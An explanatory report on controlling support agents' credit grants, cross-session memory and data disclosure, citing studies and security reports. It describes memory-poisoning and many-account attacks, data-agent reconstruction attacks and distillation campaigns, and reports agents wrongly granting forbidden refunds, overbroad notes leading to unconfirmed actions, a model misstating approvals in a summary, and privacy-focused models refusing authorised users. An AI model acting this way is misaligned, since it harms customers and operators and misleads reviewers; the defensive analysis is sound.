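Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that unbounded consumption, or uncontrolled use of AI systems, rose from tenth to sixth place in the August 2026 edition of OWASP's list of risks. According to the security company Invicti, the new entry focuses on cost asymmetry and the resources that reasoning models use.

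This guidance is mainly about the cost of running the model. A retailer that follows it fully could control its computing bill and still lose $36,000 in credits. Both the 2025 entry and the new list recommend a quota on requests from a single source, but 1,900 opportunists who ask once each will never reach it. The operator has to limit the dollars granted as well as the number of requests.

Rate limits are also less effective against concessions than against many other attacks. In an example from OWASP, an attack that needs 10,000 requests takes about a week at one request a minute, which gives the operator time to notice. But OWASP says that rate limits do not affect attacks that need only one try, and a false complaint about a late parcel usually needs only one.

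### Can training teach an agent to keep a budget?

An agent that kept to its budget on its own would avoid many refusals by the ledger. The best recent evidence on whether training can achieve this comes from Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*. They limited the text an agent could generate, the steps it could take or the calls it could make to other software. These limits apply to the agent's own work, not to what it gives away to customers.

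The researchers used two small Qwen3.5 models, with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters. Most tests took place in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps in which an agent completes errands by writing code. Before the extra training, the larger model successfully completed only 37% of tasks within a budget of 36 steps, and the smaller one 19%. With limits on generated text, the larger model kept to the budget in fewer than half its attempts. The researchers told both models the total and remaining budget at every turn, so missing information can't explain why the larger one went over.

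Training that penalised overspending helped considerably, and the improvement carried over to budgets and tasks not used in training. But no method produced perfect compliance across all budgets and settings.

One penalty gave no reward for any attempt that went over budget, while a harsher one gave such attempts a negative reward even if the agent completed the task. The harsher penalty generally produced the best compliance, but its rate of success within budget averaged 6.0 percentage points below the best method for each budget, compared with 3.3 for the milder penalty. Lamb and colleagues suggest that the harsher penalty may make agents hesitant near the limit. A support agent that hesitated in this way might refuse valid complaints even though there was still money to pay them.

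Stopping every training attempt at the limit worked less well, with an average gap of 7.6 points. Agents that could overspend and then lose the reward did better, probably because they could learn from what happened after they passed the limit. An operator who trains an agent should therefore let it overspend in simulation, where mistakes do no harm, and keep the hard limit for real customers.

The trained agents also did more in each step when they had fewer steps. With only ten steps, agents trained by three of the methods made about 1.9 software calls per step, compared with 1.5 to 1.6 when they had 32. This was sensible, and the instructions encouraged it. But a support agent with a limit on the number of credits could adapt in the same way by giving larger credits, so its budget has to be set in dollars.

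Larger models may follow budgets better than these two. But the retailer's task is harder than AppWorld's in some ways, because its budget covers thousands of separate sessions and its customers want the agent to overspend, while nobody in AppWorld argued for extra steps. Even a well-trained agent needs the ledger, since a small failure rate can add up over 20,000 conversations. Training is still worthwhile for what the ledger can't do, such as choosing the right remedy and explaining a refusal without promising money that isn't available.

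## Deciding what the agent remembers between sessions

The ledger has to record every grant to enforce a limit on the total. It's harder to decide whether the model should remember anything. An agent that starts each session with an empty context can't tell that a customer is asking for the third time, or what it gave away yesterday. But an agent that remembers its past grants may start to treat them as a rule.

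The *precedent effect* is the increase in an agent's chance of wrongly granting a request because its history contains an earlier, correct grant. *Cross-session memory* means notes, summaries or customer records that carry information from one session into later ones. Through this memory, a credit given to one customer can influence the agent's decisions about thousands of others.

### Four places to keep a past decision

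A past decision can reach a support agent from four places, and different people and programs can write to each.

| Store | What it holds | Who can write to it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | The current conversation, instructions and tool results | The operator, the customer, the model and its tools | Until the session ends |
| The model's own notes | Whatever the model expects to need later | The model, and indirectly any customer it believes | Until the model or the operator deletes them |
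| Customer record | Orders, contact details and old complaints | Staff, other software and often the agent, with comment fields for customers | As long as the retailer chooses |
| Ledger | Every concession granted or refused | Only the ledger software, after its own checks | As long as the retailer chooses |

When text is copied from one place to another, it can become unclear who wrote it. Suppose a customer of the fictional retailer writes that staff always give $15 for a late parcel. This is clearly the customer's claim in the model's context, but if the model copies it into its notes, the agent may take it as fact in the next session. The ledger avoids this problem if it accepts only order numbers, amounts and reasons from a fixed list.

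### A correct refund followed by a wrong one

Tian and colleagues have studied the precedent effect in the most detail. Their agents are small models that run on a user's device and decide whether to carry out requests from a larger model in the cloud. In each session, the agent works through a queue of ten items. One set of queues consists of refunds, and any over $200 needs a manager's approval. The others involve deleting old files, some under a legal hold, and removing software packages, some still in use.

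Each queue has two versions that differ only in the third item. In one version of the refund queue, that item is an ordinary refund. In the other, it is a large refund that a named manager has approved, so the agent should pay it. The seventh item in both versions is a large refund without approval. If the agent pays that one more often in the second version, the earlier correct payment must be the reason.

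The researchers tested 13 open-weight models from nine developers. The safe rate, the share of sessions in which the agent left the forbidden item alone, fell in every model. The table gives eight of the results.

| Model | Safe rate after an ordinary item | Safe rate after a correct precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 94.5% | 47.1% |
| Nemotron-Cascade-2 | 74.5% | 52.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 99.0% | 69.8% |
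| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.5% | 76.6% |
| Granite-4.2-8B | 94.8% | 85.9% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 100.0% | 96.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100.0% | 98.9% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 100.0% | 99.7% |

A test without a precedent would have missed most of these mistakes. Qwen3.5-9B made one mistake in 192 sessions after an ordinary item and 45 after a precedent. Seed-OSS-36B made only four mistakes in 1,536 sessions. That is few enough to be chance, but a repeat with new items found a similarly tiny effect. The published figures show each model at the sampling setting where the effect was largest. When all the models used the same setting, Qwen3.8-27B and Seed-OSS-36B made no mistakes.

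The choice of model could therefore matter a great deal to the retailer. Suppose delivery records contradict the claims of all 1,900 opportunists in the month of the forum tip. An agent that behaved like Nemotron-3.5 would wrongly credit about 104 of them after an ordinary history. With one correct credit in its context, it would wrongly credit about 1,006, at a cost of roughly $15,000 if no ledger stopped it. An agent that behaved like Seed-OSS-36B would credit about five.

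The effect also appeared in a simulated telecoms support desk, where the models could reason before acting. The agent was not allowed to lift a line's suspension after the contract had ended. Nemotron-3.5 broke this rule in 237 of 384 sessions when it had just correctly lifted another suspension, but in 18 of 384 when it had just turned on roaming. The effect was much smaller in Qwen3.5-9B, where violations rose from 2 to 19 in 768 sessions.

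### Ten fresh sessions

Tian and colleagues also sent the same forbidden request to nine of the models ten times, each time in a new session. With the precedent, the share of cases in which Nemotron-3.5 granted the request at least once rose from 18% to 75%. The share rose from 7% to 45% for Qwen3.5-4B and from 22% to 28% for Granite-4.2-8B. The formula for repeated asking overstates the risk here too. Given Nemotron-3.5's average error rate of 53% per attempt, it predicts that the model would almost certainly grant the request at least once, compared with the observed 75%.

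Every new session contained the same queue, including the earlier correct grant, so the experiment doesn't show a precedent passing from one session to the next. But memory between sessions could recreate these conditions in a shop. If the agent starts each session with notes that include yesterday's credit, a customer who tries again has a precedent in place every time.

### Copying the action and missing the status

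To find the cause, the researchers edited the agents' histories. They replaced the payment of the approved refund with a decision to skip it and left everything else unchanged, including the manager's approval. The agents then became more likely to skip the unapproved refund too. The same edit to an ordinary item changed the skip rate only about a fifth as much. The agents were therefore copying what they had done with a similar item, rather than just following a general habit of repeating themselves.

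The effect tended to be stronger when the approved request more closely resembled the forbidden one. Without a precedent, Qwen3.5-4B never paid a forbidden refund of $2,400. It paid in 14% of sessions after an approved refund of $210 and in 56% after one of $2,150. One precedent was enough to produce the effect, and three more added little. The effect also persisted when the forbidden item came eight places later.

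The agents' explanations could mislead a reviewer. In one closing summary, Qwen3.5-9B wrote that two large refunds "had manager approval", although only one did. A reviewer would have had to check the refund records to notice the error.

Writing each item's status beside it removed at least 87% of the effect in every model tested this way, and restating the rule helped less. The retailer's agent should therefore receive a line such as "delivered on time, no credit due for lateness" with the order. Tian and colleagues point out that a system with access to the true status could block the action, as the retailer's ledger does. The status line still helps because it makes the agent less likely to promise a credit that the ledger will block.

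### Training the habit out

The study's remedy is a training method called Paired Decision Distillation. Qwen3.8-27B, a model that the precedent effect barely changes, works through queues that contain both an approved exception and a forbidden item, in either order. Other models then learn to reproduce its replies at four points: the approved item, the forbidden item, one ordinary item and one move to the next item. The training adjusts a small add-on to the model and leaves the original weights unchanged.

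In all eleven models trained this way, the safe rate after a precedent rose to at least 99.9% on new items of the same kinds. The models still carried out the approved exceptions at least as often as before, so the improvement didn't come from refusing everything. On two new kinds of task, the improvement did not carry over for Nemotron-Cascade-2 and Jais-3-7B.

The approved exceptions were essential to the training. Training without them cut Granite-4.2-8B's safe rate to 42%, about half its rate with no training at all. A retailer that trains its agent only on examples of bad claims could see a similar drop.

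A retailer that rents a closed model may not be able to train it. It could instead have the same model judge each grant again in a new context without the earlier items. This removed the effect in six of seven models, but the agents also asked the user more questions about ordinary items. An extra model call probably costs far less than a $15 credit, so the main drawbacks would be the delay and the added questions.

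These results come from models with at most 36 billion parameters, mostly with reasoning turned off. Nobody argued with the agents, and each queue came from a single requester in a single session, so the study provides little evidence about agents that serve many customers. In a new task about sending contracts for signature, none of seven models showed the effect clearly.

### Notes that outgrow their occasion

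*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on larger models and on memory that passes between sessions. In one experiment, a user asked for a minor coding chore, such as deleting an old to-do file, and told the agent to stop asking for confirmation. The agent finished the chore and wrote a note for future sessions. In a new session, it then faced a high-stakes task with a good reason to check with the user first, such as cancelling a care visit at which a patient was due to receive medication.

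The table shows how often five Claude models acted without asking in 100 such scenarios from everyday life.

| Model | No memory | Transcript of the chore | The model's own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.4% | 34% | 79% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.6% | 23% | 58% |
| Sonnet 5 | 11% | 14% | 39% |
| Opus 4.8 | 1% | 17% | 16% |
| Fable 5 | 1% | 3% | 5% |

For most of the models, a note did more harm than the full transcript, probably because the notes recorded the user's permission without the occasion for it. One note read that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". An AI judge rated 93% of 599 notes as broader than the user's instruction. But narrower wording gave little protection. Even notes rated as fairly narrow led to unsafe actions in 79% of cases, compared with 86% for the broadest, so an operator can't approve an agent's notes just by reading them.

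A support agent could make the same mistake with money. It might remember "The manager approved a credit for this customer" as "give credits for late parcels". The researchers designed their scenarios to provoke the failure, so the rates don't predict how often it would happen in a shop. Fable 5's low rate is encouraging, but it was still about four times its rate without memory.

Notes about a person's feelings also changed later judgements. Notes written after a user asked for kindness made the models 26 to 35 percentage points more likely to prefer that user's weaker poem. After a user complained about lax feedback, Opus 4.7 found flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, up from 1%. If a support agent writes "very upset, be gentle" or "tends to exaggerate" about a customer, the note could similarly affect how it judges every later complaint. The retailer should stop its agent from writing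 free-text notes about customers' character or mood.

### When small refunds become a standing practice

*MemEvoBench* includes a customer service risk in which an agent remembers several small refunds and turns them into a general rule. In its example, a user asks how to spend less time on minor order disputes, and the assistant recommends approving anything under 15 to 20 yuan (about $2 to $3) without investigation. Each past refund may have been sensible, because investigating a $2 dispute can cost more than refunding it. But a standing rule gives everyone who hears of it a reason to make a claim.

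Other examples show the same pattern. An agent remembers full refunds for lost parcels and suggests one to a customer who signed for a delivery with an accessory missing. Another remembers a seven-day return policy and applies it to shoes the customer has worn outside.

The main test has 108 questions in seven domains, including 18 about customer service. For each question, the agent is given five memories, two correct and three subtly misleading. After each answer, the system adds it to the memory and asks a related question, for three rounds in all. In some runs, a simulated user also praises risky answers and complains about cautious ones. An AI judge decides whether each answer shows the risk being tested.

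Without feedback, the nine models gave misled answers about as often in the third round (75%) as in the first (76%). With biased feedback, the rate rose from 76% to 86%. Adding the agent's own answers to its memory therefore did little harm unless the feedback rewarded bad answers. Customers who receive a credit are likely to rate the conversation highly, so a retailer that stores those ratings as lessons for its agent may teach it to be generous with credits.

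The researchers tried two defences. One was an instruction to put safety first and ignore bad memories. The other gave the agent two tools, one for correcting its memories and one for searching the web. These are the average rates of misled answers in the third round.

| Defence | No feedback | Biased feedback |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 86% |
| Safety instruction | 55% | 70% |
| Correction and search tools | 35% | 50% |

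The tools helped most, but agents were still misled in half their answers when users rewarded bad advice. A correction tool is also risky in a shop, because a customer can persuade the agent that a true record is wrong and get it to rewrite the record. The tool should therefore never apply to the ledger.

The test exaggerates ordinary conditions, since most of the memories are misleading by design, and its newest models date from 2025. Still, memory seems to cause much of the harm in the question test. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave misled answers to 27% of first-round questions without memory and 67% with it. The evidence is less convincing in a separate test, where agents carried out tasks with tools. Two Qwen models failed about as often without memory, so their failures must have had other causes.

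### Past cases as examples

A retailer might try to make its agent consistent by showing it similar cases from the ledger. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, tested this on refund and claim requests. They chose close calls, which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sometimes approved and sometimes denied. The model then decided each one again after seeing three very similar past cases. The researchers separately varied the facts of those cases and their recorded decisions.

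| Decision recorded on the past cases | Approval rate when their facts support approval | Approval rate when their facts support denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 44% | 74% |
| None shown | 33% | 59% |
| Denied | 6% | 29% |

Changing the recorded decisions from "denied" to "approved" raised the approval rate by 42 points on average. The facts lowered it, possibly because a borderline claim looks weak beside three clearly valid ones. The facts had a similar effect on requests that human judges would have approved and on those they would have denied, so they did not simply correct the model's mistakes.

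Even accurate records changed the results. With no past cases, the model approved 55% of the requests. It approved 44% after seeing correctly approved cases and 29% after seeing correctly denied ones. A retailer that showed its agent accurate records could therefore make it stricter without changing the policy.

The recorded decisions had the most effect when the past cases were near-copies of the request. When they resembled a different request under the same policy, the effect shrank from 43 points to 9. This is a problem for a retailer after a forum tip, because hundreds of customers then tell nearly the same story. A search for similar cases would find near-copies, and if the agent had approved the early ones, those recorded approvals would make it more likely to approve the rest.

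Yao and colleagues also tried to catch wrong records by having a model decide the stored cases again before showing them. When a quarter of the recorded decisions had been reversed at random, this check reduced their main measure of the harm by an estimated 31% to 50%, short of the planned 70%. The check did better in a later analysis that left out some of the model's errors.

It is safer to keep other customers' cases out of the agent's context. If staff notice that the agent treats similar complaints differently, they can study the cases themselves and write a clearer rule.

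### Many customers, one set of notes

The risks are greater if every session reads and writes the same notes. Suppose the agent handles 20,000 conversations a month and writes down one false general rule in every thousand. It adds 20 false rules a month, and each can affect every customer until somebody removes it. With separate notes for each customer, a false rule affects only the customer whose conversation produced it.

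A shared store also lets attackers reach other people's sessions. Liang and colleagues cite an attack called MINJA, in which a user gets an agent to store malicious records just by sending it queries. Someone with forty accounts could make a false rule look well established by having each account repeat it. *MemEvoBench* builds such false agreement into some of its memories, because a model may mistake several matching entries for reliable evidence.

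The retailer can still share what it learns. Staff can read a sample of conversations and add a rule to the agent's instructions, with a date and the name of the person who approved it. This is slower than letting the agent write the rule, but no customer can add one just by talking to the agent.

### Keeping customers' information apart

A memory that covers all customers can also leak information. Yang and colleagues tested 26 models as gatekeepers of confidential information, such as a salary database that only the head of personnel may see. Some users asked for information they had no right to see, and some of them pretended to have permission. The researchers scored each model on privacy (withholding information from unauthorized users) and utility (giving it to authorized ones).

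| Model | Privacy | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.9 | 60.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 98.1 | 92.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1 | 84.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.3 | 97.5 |

Some models protected information largely by being unhelpful to everyone. A model can do well on both privacy and helpfulness, as GLM-5.3 did, although even it sometimes disclosed what it shouldn't have. Privacy tended to weaken as a conversation went on. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth, so a customer who keeps asking may eventually learn something private.

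The scenarios were synthetic workplaces in which one model held everyone's information and had to decide who could see what. A shop doesn't need to put its agent in that position. Yang and colleagues recommend authorisation checks outside the model. The simplest version is a lookup tool that returns only the logged-in account's orders, so the agent can't reveal another customer's complaint because it never enters the agent's context.

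The same applies to information about what other customers received. An agent with a record of granting forty credits today might mention it to reassure a customer, who could then pass it on to others as a tip.

### A record for one credit

Suppose a customer of the retailer complains on 3 March that a parcel came two days late. The courier's record confirms it, and the ledger approves a $15 credit. The record of that credit could look like this.

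| Field | Example | Does the model see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint and order | C-7719, order 48213 | Yes, if the customer asks about this order |
| Ground, from a fixed list | Late delivery | Yes, for this order |
| Evidence | Courier record, two days late | Yes, for this order |
| Decision, amount and date | Granted, $15, 3 March | Yes, for this order |
| Scope | This complaint only | Yes, for this order |
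| Approval | Ledger, version 14 of the rules | No |
| Customer account | A-20931 | No |
| Scrambled payment-card code | 8f3c…a1 | No |
| Budget left after the grant | $645 | No |

Liang and colleagues suggest a memory should record the task, the occasion and who gave permission. The fields for the complaint, date, scope and approval follow that suggestion. Nobody has tested it yet, so the retailer should run the same complaints with and without the record and compare the agent's decisions.

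If the customer writes again about order 48213, the model's context includes the fact that the retailer has already paid for the late delivery and owes no further credit for it. If the customer complains about another order, the context includes only that order's status. It omits the March credit because a correct grant for a similar complaint is the kind of history that led agents to make mistakes in Tian and colleagues' study. The ledger still counts the credit towards the customer's quota.

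The model must not see other customers' records, the remaining budget or any suspicion that the account belongs to a fraudster. Separate software can use the account and card codes to look for linked accounts while monitoring live traffic. The record also leaves out the customer's original message, because a persuasive story could influence the next decision. It leaves out the agent's reasons for granting the credit too, because they may be wrong even when they sound sensible.

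The ledger keeps refusals in the same way, but this means that a mistaken refusal lasts. If the agent wrongly refuses one in ten of the retailer's 500 honest complainants, 50 people a month will get the same wrong answer however often they ask. The agent should be able to submit new evidence to the ledger, and staff should be able to reverse a decision by adding a correction, keeping the original entry for anyone who later checks what went wrong.

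The parts of the record can expire at different times. The model could lose access to it 90 days after delivery, if the retailer stops accepting complaints about an order then. The retailer might keep the account and card codes for a year, because someone with many accounts could easily wait out a shorter period. After that, it can delete everything that identifies the customer and keep the date, ground and amount, which it needs to estimate next year's demand. Tax or privacy law may require different periods.

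## Limiting information that is given out piece by piece

An agent can also give away information, which a ledger can't total in dollars. Suppose the fictional retailer has a second agent that uses personnel records to answer questions from staff. It is allowed to report the average salary of any group of five or more people, but never one person's salary.

A manager asks for the average salary of the 10 people in a team, and the agent answers $52,000. The manager then asks for the average of the 9 without Ana, and the agent answers $50,000. The ten salaries add up to $520,000 and the nine to $450,000, so the two answers, each permitted on its own, together reveal that Ana earns exactly $70,000.

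Dwork and Roth (2014) call this a differencing attack in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*. In their example, someone asks a medical database how many people have the sickle cell trait, and then how many people not named X have it. A larger minimum group size does not prevent the attack, because both groups can be as large as the database allows. Rounding the two averages to the nearest $1,000 helps a little. It leaves Ana's salary uncertain by up to $9,500 either way, but questions about other groups can narrow that range.

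This can happen without anyone intending it. If the agent reports the team's average pay every month and Ana leaves in April, anyone can work out what she earned by comparing the March and April reports, as long as nobody else's pay changed.

Answers other than averages can also be harmless alone but revealing when combined. In the experiments in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025), several agents each hold part of the data. One might match customer numbers to names and another might match customer numbers to products, so their combined answers reveal who bought what. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, uses the term *compositional leakage* for answers that each comply with policy but together disclose something that no single answer does.

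### Why refusing the dangerous question is hard

The agent could keep a history of questions and refuse any that would complete such a calculation. This is called query auditing, and it has several problems.

A refusal can give the answer away. Suppose the agent has said that the highest salary in a team of ten is $90,000, and someone then asks for the highest salary among the nine people other than Ana. If one of them also earns $90,000, the answer is $90,000 again and reveals nothing new about Ana. If only Ana earns that much, the true answer would expose her salary, so the agent refuses. Anyone who knows how the agent decides can then infer from the refusal that Ana earns $90,000. To prevent this, the agent has to decide whether to refuse based only on the questions and its earlier answers, so it must also refuse when a colleague earns $90,000 and the answer would be harmless.

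Recognising a dangerous question is also difficult, because differently worded questions can describe the same group. "The team without Ana" may be the same nine people as "everyone who joined before 2021". Dwork and Roth point out that checking a new question against the history can take more computing than is feasible. If the questions can take enough different forms, there may be no procedure that can decide whether two of them make a differencing attack.

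The agent must also know what earlier askers learned and whether they share it. Suppose one manager asks about all ten people and another asks about nine of them. If the agent keeps a separate history for each manager, the two can combine their answers to learn about the tenth person. If it keeps one history for everyone, it must refuse to tell any other manager about the nine once the first has asked about all ten, even if the managers never speak to each other. Neither kind of history includes what people learn elsewhere, such as from a payslip left on a printer.

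A small organisation can avoid much of this by choosing in advance which statistics to release. Staff check the whole list for dangerous combinations, and the agent quotes only from that list. It then doesn't matter if people share the answers they get, because everyone is allowed to know everything on the list. However, the agent can't answer a new question until somebody has checked it.

### A budget with a proved rule for adding up

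Differential privacy allows new questions but adds random noise to each answer. It limits how much all the answers together can reveal about one person, whatever else the askers know.

Dwork, in *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis*, gives the formal definition. Let *D* and *D*′ be two databases that are identical except that one contains an extra person's record. A randomised way of answering, *K*, is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible answers *S*,

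Pr[*K*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*K*(*D*′) ∈ *S*].

In other words, adding or removing one person changes the probability of any answer by a factor of at most *e*^ε, where ε (epsilon) measures the privacy loss. Suppose someone knows everyone on the retailer's list of customers who received a credit, except that they think there is a 50% chance Ana is on it too. An answer with ε = 0.1 can raise that to at most 52.5%. With ε = 1 the maximum is 73%, and with ε = 10 it is 99.995%. Dwork suggests values such as 0.01 or 0.1, and in some cases ln 2 or ln 3 (about 0.7 or 1.1), but regards the choice as a social question.

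The usual method for a count adds noise from the Laplace distribution, whose density at *z* is proportional to *e*^(−ε|*z*|). One person can change a count by at most 1, and moving this distribution by 1 changes its density by a factor of at most *e*^ε, as the definition requires. The noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε, or about 14 when ε is 0.1. A report of 800 credits would still be useful with an error of that size.

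Differential privacy would make the average salary of ten people too inaccurate to be useful. If salaries can be anything up to $200,000, one person can change the team's total by up to $200,000. At ε = 0.1, the noise in the average then has a standard deviation of about $283,000, compared with $283 for 10,000 employees. Differential privacy can't give the manager an accurate answer about a small team because that answer would depend too much on each person in it.

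### One hundred questions

Adding random noise to each answer isn't enough to protect information if people can keep asking. Someone who asks for the same count 100 times and averages the answers reduces the typical error from 14 to 1.4. Dwork explains that storing the first answer and repeating it can't fully fix this, because the agent may not recognise the same question when it is worded differently. The operator has to count the privacy loss from every answer.

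The rule for adding losses is called *basic composition*. The probability of a particular pair of answers is the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second given the first. Removing Ana's record changes each of these probabilities by a factor of at most *e*^ε, so it changes their product by a factor of at most *e*^(2ε). After *k* answers, the total loss is at most *k*ε, even if the asker chooses each question after seeing the previous answer.

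A looser version of the definition adds a small number δ to the right-hand side, roughly an allowance for the guarantee to fail. *Composition Theorems for Multiple Differential Privacy Constraints* (2026) gives the matching rule that *k* answers, each with loss (ε, δ), have a total loss of at most (*k*ε, *k*δ).

*Advanced composition* gives a lower total when there are many questions. As stated in *Advances in Differential Privacy and Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2024), the total loss is at most (ε′, *k*δ + δ′), where

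ε′ = √(2*k* ln(1/δ′)) × ε + *k*ε(*e*^ε − 1).

The operator chooses δ′, the extra allowance for failure. The main term grows with the square root of *k* because answers that happen to point towards the truth about Ana partly cancel out those that point away from it.

Suppose staff ask 100 questions, each answered with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, and the operator sets δ′ at one in a million. Basic composition gives a total privacy loss of 10, and advanced composition gives 5.26 + 1.05 = 6.31. The second figure is much lower, but a loss of that size could still raise a 50% suspicion to 99.8%. Keeping the total near 1 would require much more noise in each answer.

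| Loss per answer (ε) | Typical error in a count | Total for 100 answers, basic | Total for 100 answers, advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14 | 10 | 6.31 |
| 0.018 | 79 | 1.8 | 0.98 |
| 0.01 | 141 | 1 | 0.54 |

With advanced composition, the retailer can therefore answer 100 questions within a budget of 1 at a typical error of 79 instead of 141. The simple sum gives a lower total for short series, and at ε = 0.1 the advanced formula is better only from the 35th question onwards. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) proves a tighter bound than either.

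Combining questions can reduce the calculated privacy loss more than using a better formula to add up the losses. If each customer belongs to one region and can receive one credit, a table of credits in 50 regions adds the same privacy loss as a single count, because removing a customer changes only one number in the table. Fifty separate questions would add 50 times as much under basic composition.

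### When the budget runs out

Once the budget is used up, the agent must stop answering new questions about those records. It can still repeat old answers, since doing so reveals nothing new. Refusing also reveals nothing about the records, because the refusal depends only on how many questions people have asked and how much of the budget each one used.

The agent could instead make each answer less accurate than the last. Dwork describes using half of the remaining budget each time, so that it never runs out. With a budget of 1, the first count would have a typical error of about 3, the fifth 45 and the tenth 1,448, at which point an answer might be no more useful than a refusal.

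Unlike a budget for credits, this one can't refill, because nobody can take back an answer. A retailer that allows a loss of 1 each month on the same records has allowed a total of 12 by the end of the year. New customers' records can have a new budget. Everyone who might share answers has to share one budget, since ten employees with a budget of 1 each could together cause a total loss of 10. But sharing a budget means that one curious analyst can use up what everyone else needed.

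Adding noise more cleverly wouldn't remove the limit. Dwork and Roth cite a general law that overly accurate answers to too many questions destroy privacy, whatever the method. Suppose a database holds one yes-or-no fact about each of 10,000 customers and reports how many customers in any group are a "yes", always to within 20 of the true count. Someone who could ask about every possible group could rebuild the database with at most 80 mistakes.

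To do so, they look for any list of yeses and noes that fits every answer to within 20. For the group of customers who are really yes, the list's count and the true count are both within 20 of the same answer, so they differ by at most 40. The list can only be wrong about these customers by marking a yes as a no, so it makes at most 40 mistakes among them. By the same argument, it makes at most 40 among the noes. Asking about every group is impossible in practice, but Dwork reports later results in which the number of questions needed is only proportional to the number of people, if the errors are small compared with the square root of that number (here 100).

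### Why free text is not covered

These guarantees apply to answers from a mechanism that adds carefully measured noise. A support agent that reads customers' records and writes a reply has no such mechanism. Language models choose their words partly at random, but nobody has matched that randomness to how much one record can change the reply. By Dwork's definition, an answer that could never occur without Ana's record must never occur with it either. If the agent quotes Ana's complaint about a cracked mug on her daughter's birthday, that sentence would be almost impossible without her record, so no useful value of ε describes the privacy loss.

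Adding noise to a sentence also makes little sense. Dwork describes another method, the exponential mechanism, which chooses from a set of possible outputs and gives better ones a higher probability. An agent could use it to name the month's most common complaint from a fixed list. For anything longer, the retailer can have a separate query tool add the noise and give the agent only the tool's results. Whatever the agent then writes about those numbers adds no further privacy loss, provided it has no other access to the records.

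### Agents that check one query at a time

Current products seem to lack this kind of control. In *Data Agents Under Attack*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four open-source agents and two commercial ones (Databricks Genie and Google's BigQuery agent) that answer questions by writing and running their own database queries. The researchers wrote 25 test cases for each of 14 kinds of attack and ran 3,075 tests in all, including some with other language models.

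Two kinds of attack rebuilt protected records from the answers to queries that were each allowed. In one, the user asked a series of questions. In the other, the user set a single broad task and the agent planned the queries itself. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| System | User asks the series | Agent plans the series |
|---|---|---|
| Four open-source systems | 8–44% | 20–40% |
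| BigQuery | 12% | 12% |
| Databricks Genie | 0% | 4% |

The commercial systems did better, but each percentage is based on 25 cases, so 12% is three successes. A system that failed one time in ten would still pass all 25 about 7% of the time. When the researchers replaced the model in one open-source system with each of three others, success fell from 44% to between 16% and 32% for the user's own series, and from 40% to between 4% and 8% when the agent did the planning.

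Wang and colleagues attribute the weakness to policies that check each tool call separately and don't track cumulative disclosure. The figures don't show how many attacks a running total would have stopped, because the same attacks also exploited database accounts with overly broad access. Some successful attacks may also have fallen short of a full reconstruction, since any unauthorised effect counted as a success. The paper recommends tracking what an agent releases over a whole session. That would be too narrow for the retailer, because a user could ask about ten people in one session and nine in another. The retailer should instead track how much has been released from the records in total, across all users and sessions.

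Other evidence suggests that slow accumulation is often not the main problem. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) followed 970 runs of multi-agent systems for up to 20 turns each. The average number of protected values disclosed per run rose from 0.02 after one turn to 0.32 after twenty. But of 311 first disclosures, 188 came between the first and third turns, and the paper found no sustained accumulation after that. An operator should therefore fix direct leaks before building more elaborate defenses. However, the measure counts only values that the agents disclosed, so it may miss a salary that somebody works out from two averages.

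### Copying a model through ordinary questions

Differential privacy limits how much answers reveal about any one person's record. It doesn't protect the agent's own ability, and every good answer reveals a little of that. *Distillation* means training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. It is a normal technique that AI companies use on their own models, but a rival can also use it to copy a model without permission.

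Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of under 700 per account. One typical prompt asked the model to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. Anthropic says such a prompt "may seem benign on its own", and that the pattern became clear only when variations arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts.

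By September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described further campaigns by seven Chinese labs. The largest, which it attributes to Alibaba, involved over 151 million exchanges between May and July. Dividing the published totals by the number of accounts shows how much the campaigns differed in exchanges per account, the figure that a per-account limit would restrict.

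| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, on its busiest day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | About 860 |
| Xiaomi, over 20 days | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot, over ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |

A daily quota of 100 requests would have severely limited Alibaba's traffic but not, on average, Moonshot's. Many of Moonshot's requests were also ordinary, because its own customers had written them. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded their questions to Claude, showed them Claude's answers and saved at least some of the exchanges for training.

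These accusations come from a company with a commercial interest, and TechInformed noted in February that none of the three labs had responded publicly. Three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, have since supported the central claim in a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns (2026). It names six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba. It is harder to say how much of the rivals' progress came from copying.

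There is also no obvious figure for the aggregate limit. Anthropic says its own research achieved significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it doesn't say how many fewer. An operator protecting personal records can decide how much total loss to accept and calculate how many questions that allows. Anthropic offers no such calculation for a model's abilities, so a provider has to set the limit by judgement. Each provider also sees only part of the total, because the campaigns spread their requests over several providers. The agencies therefore advise companies to compare activity with each other.

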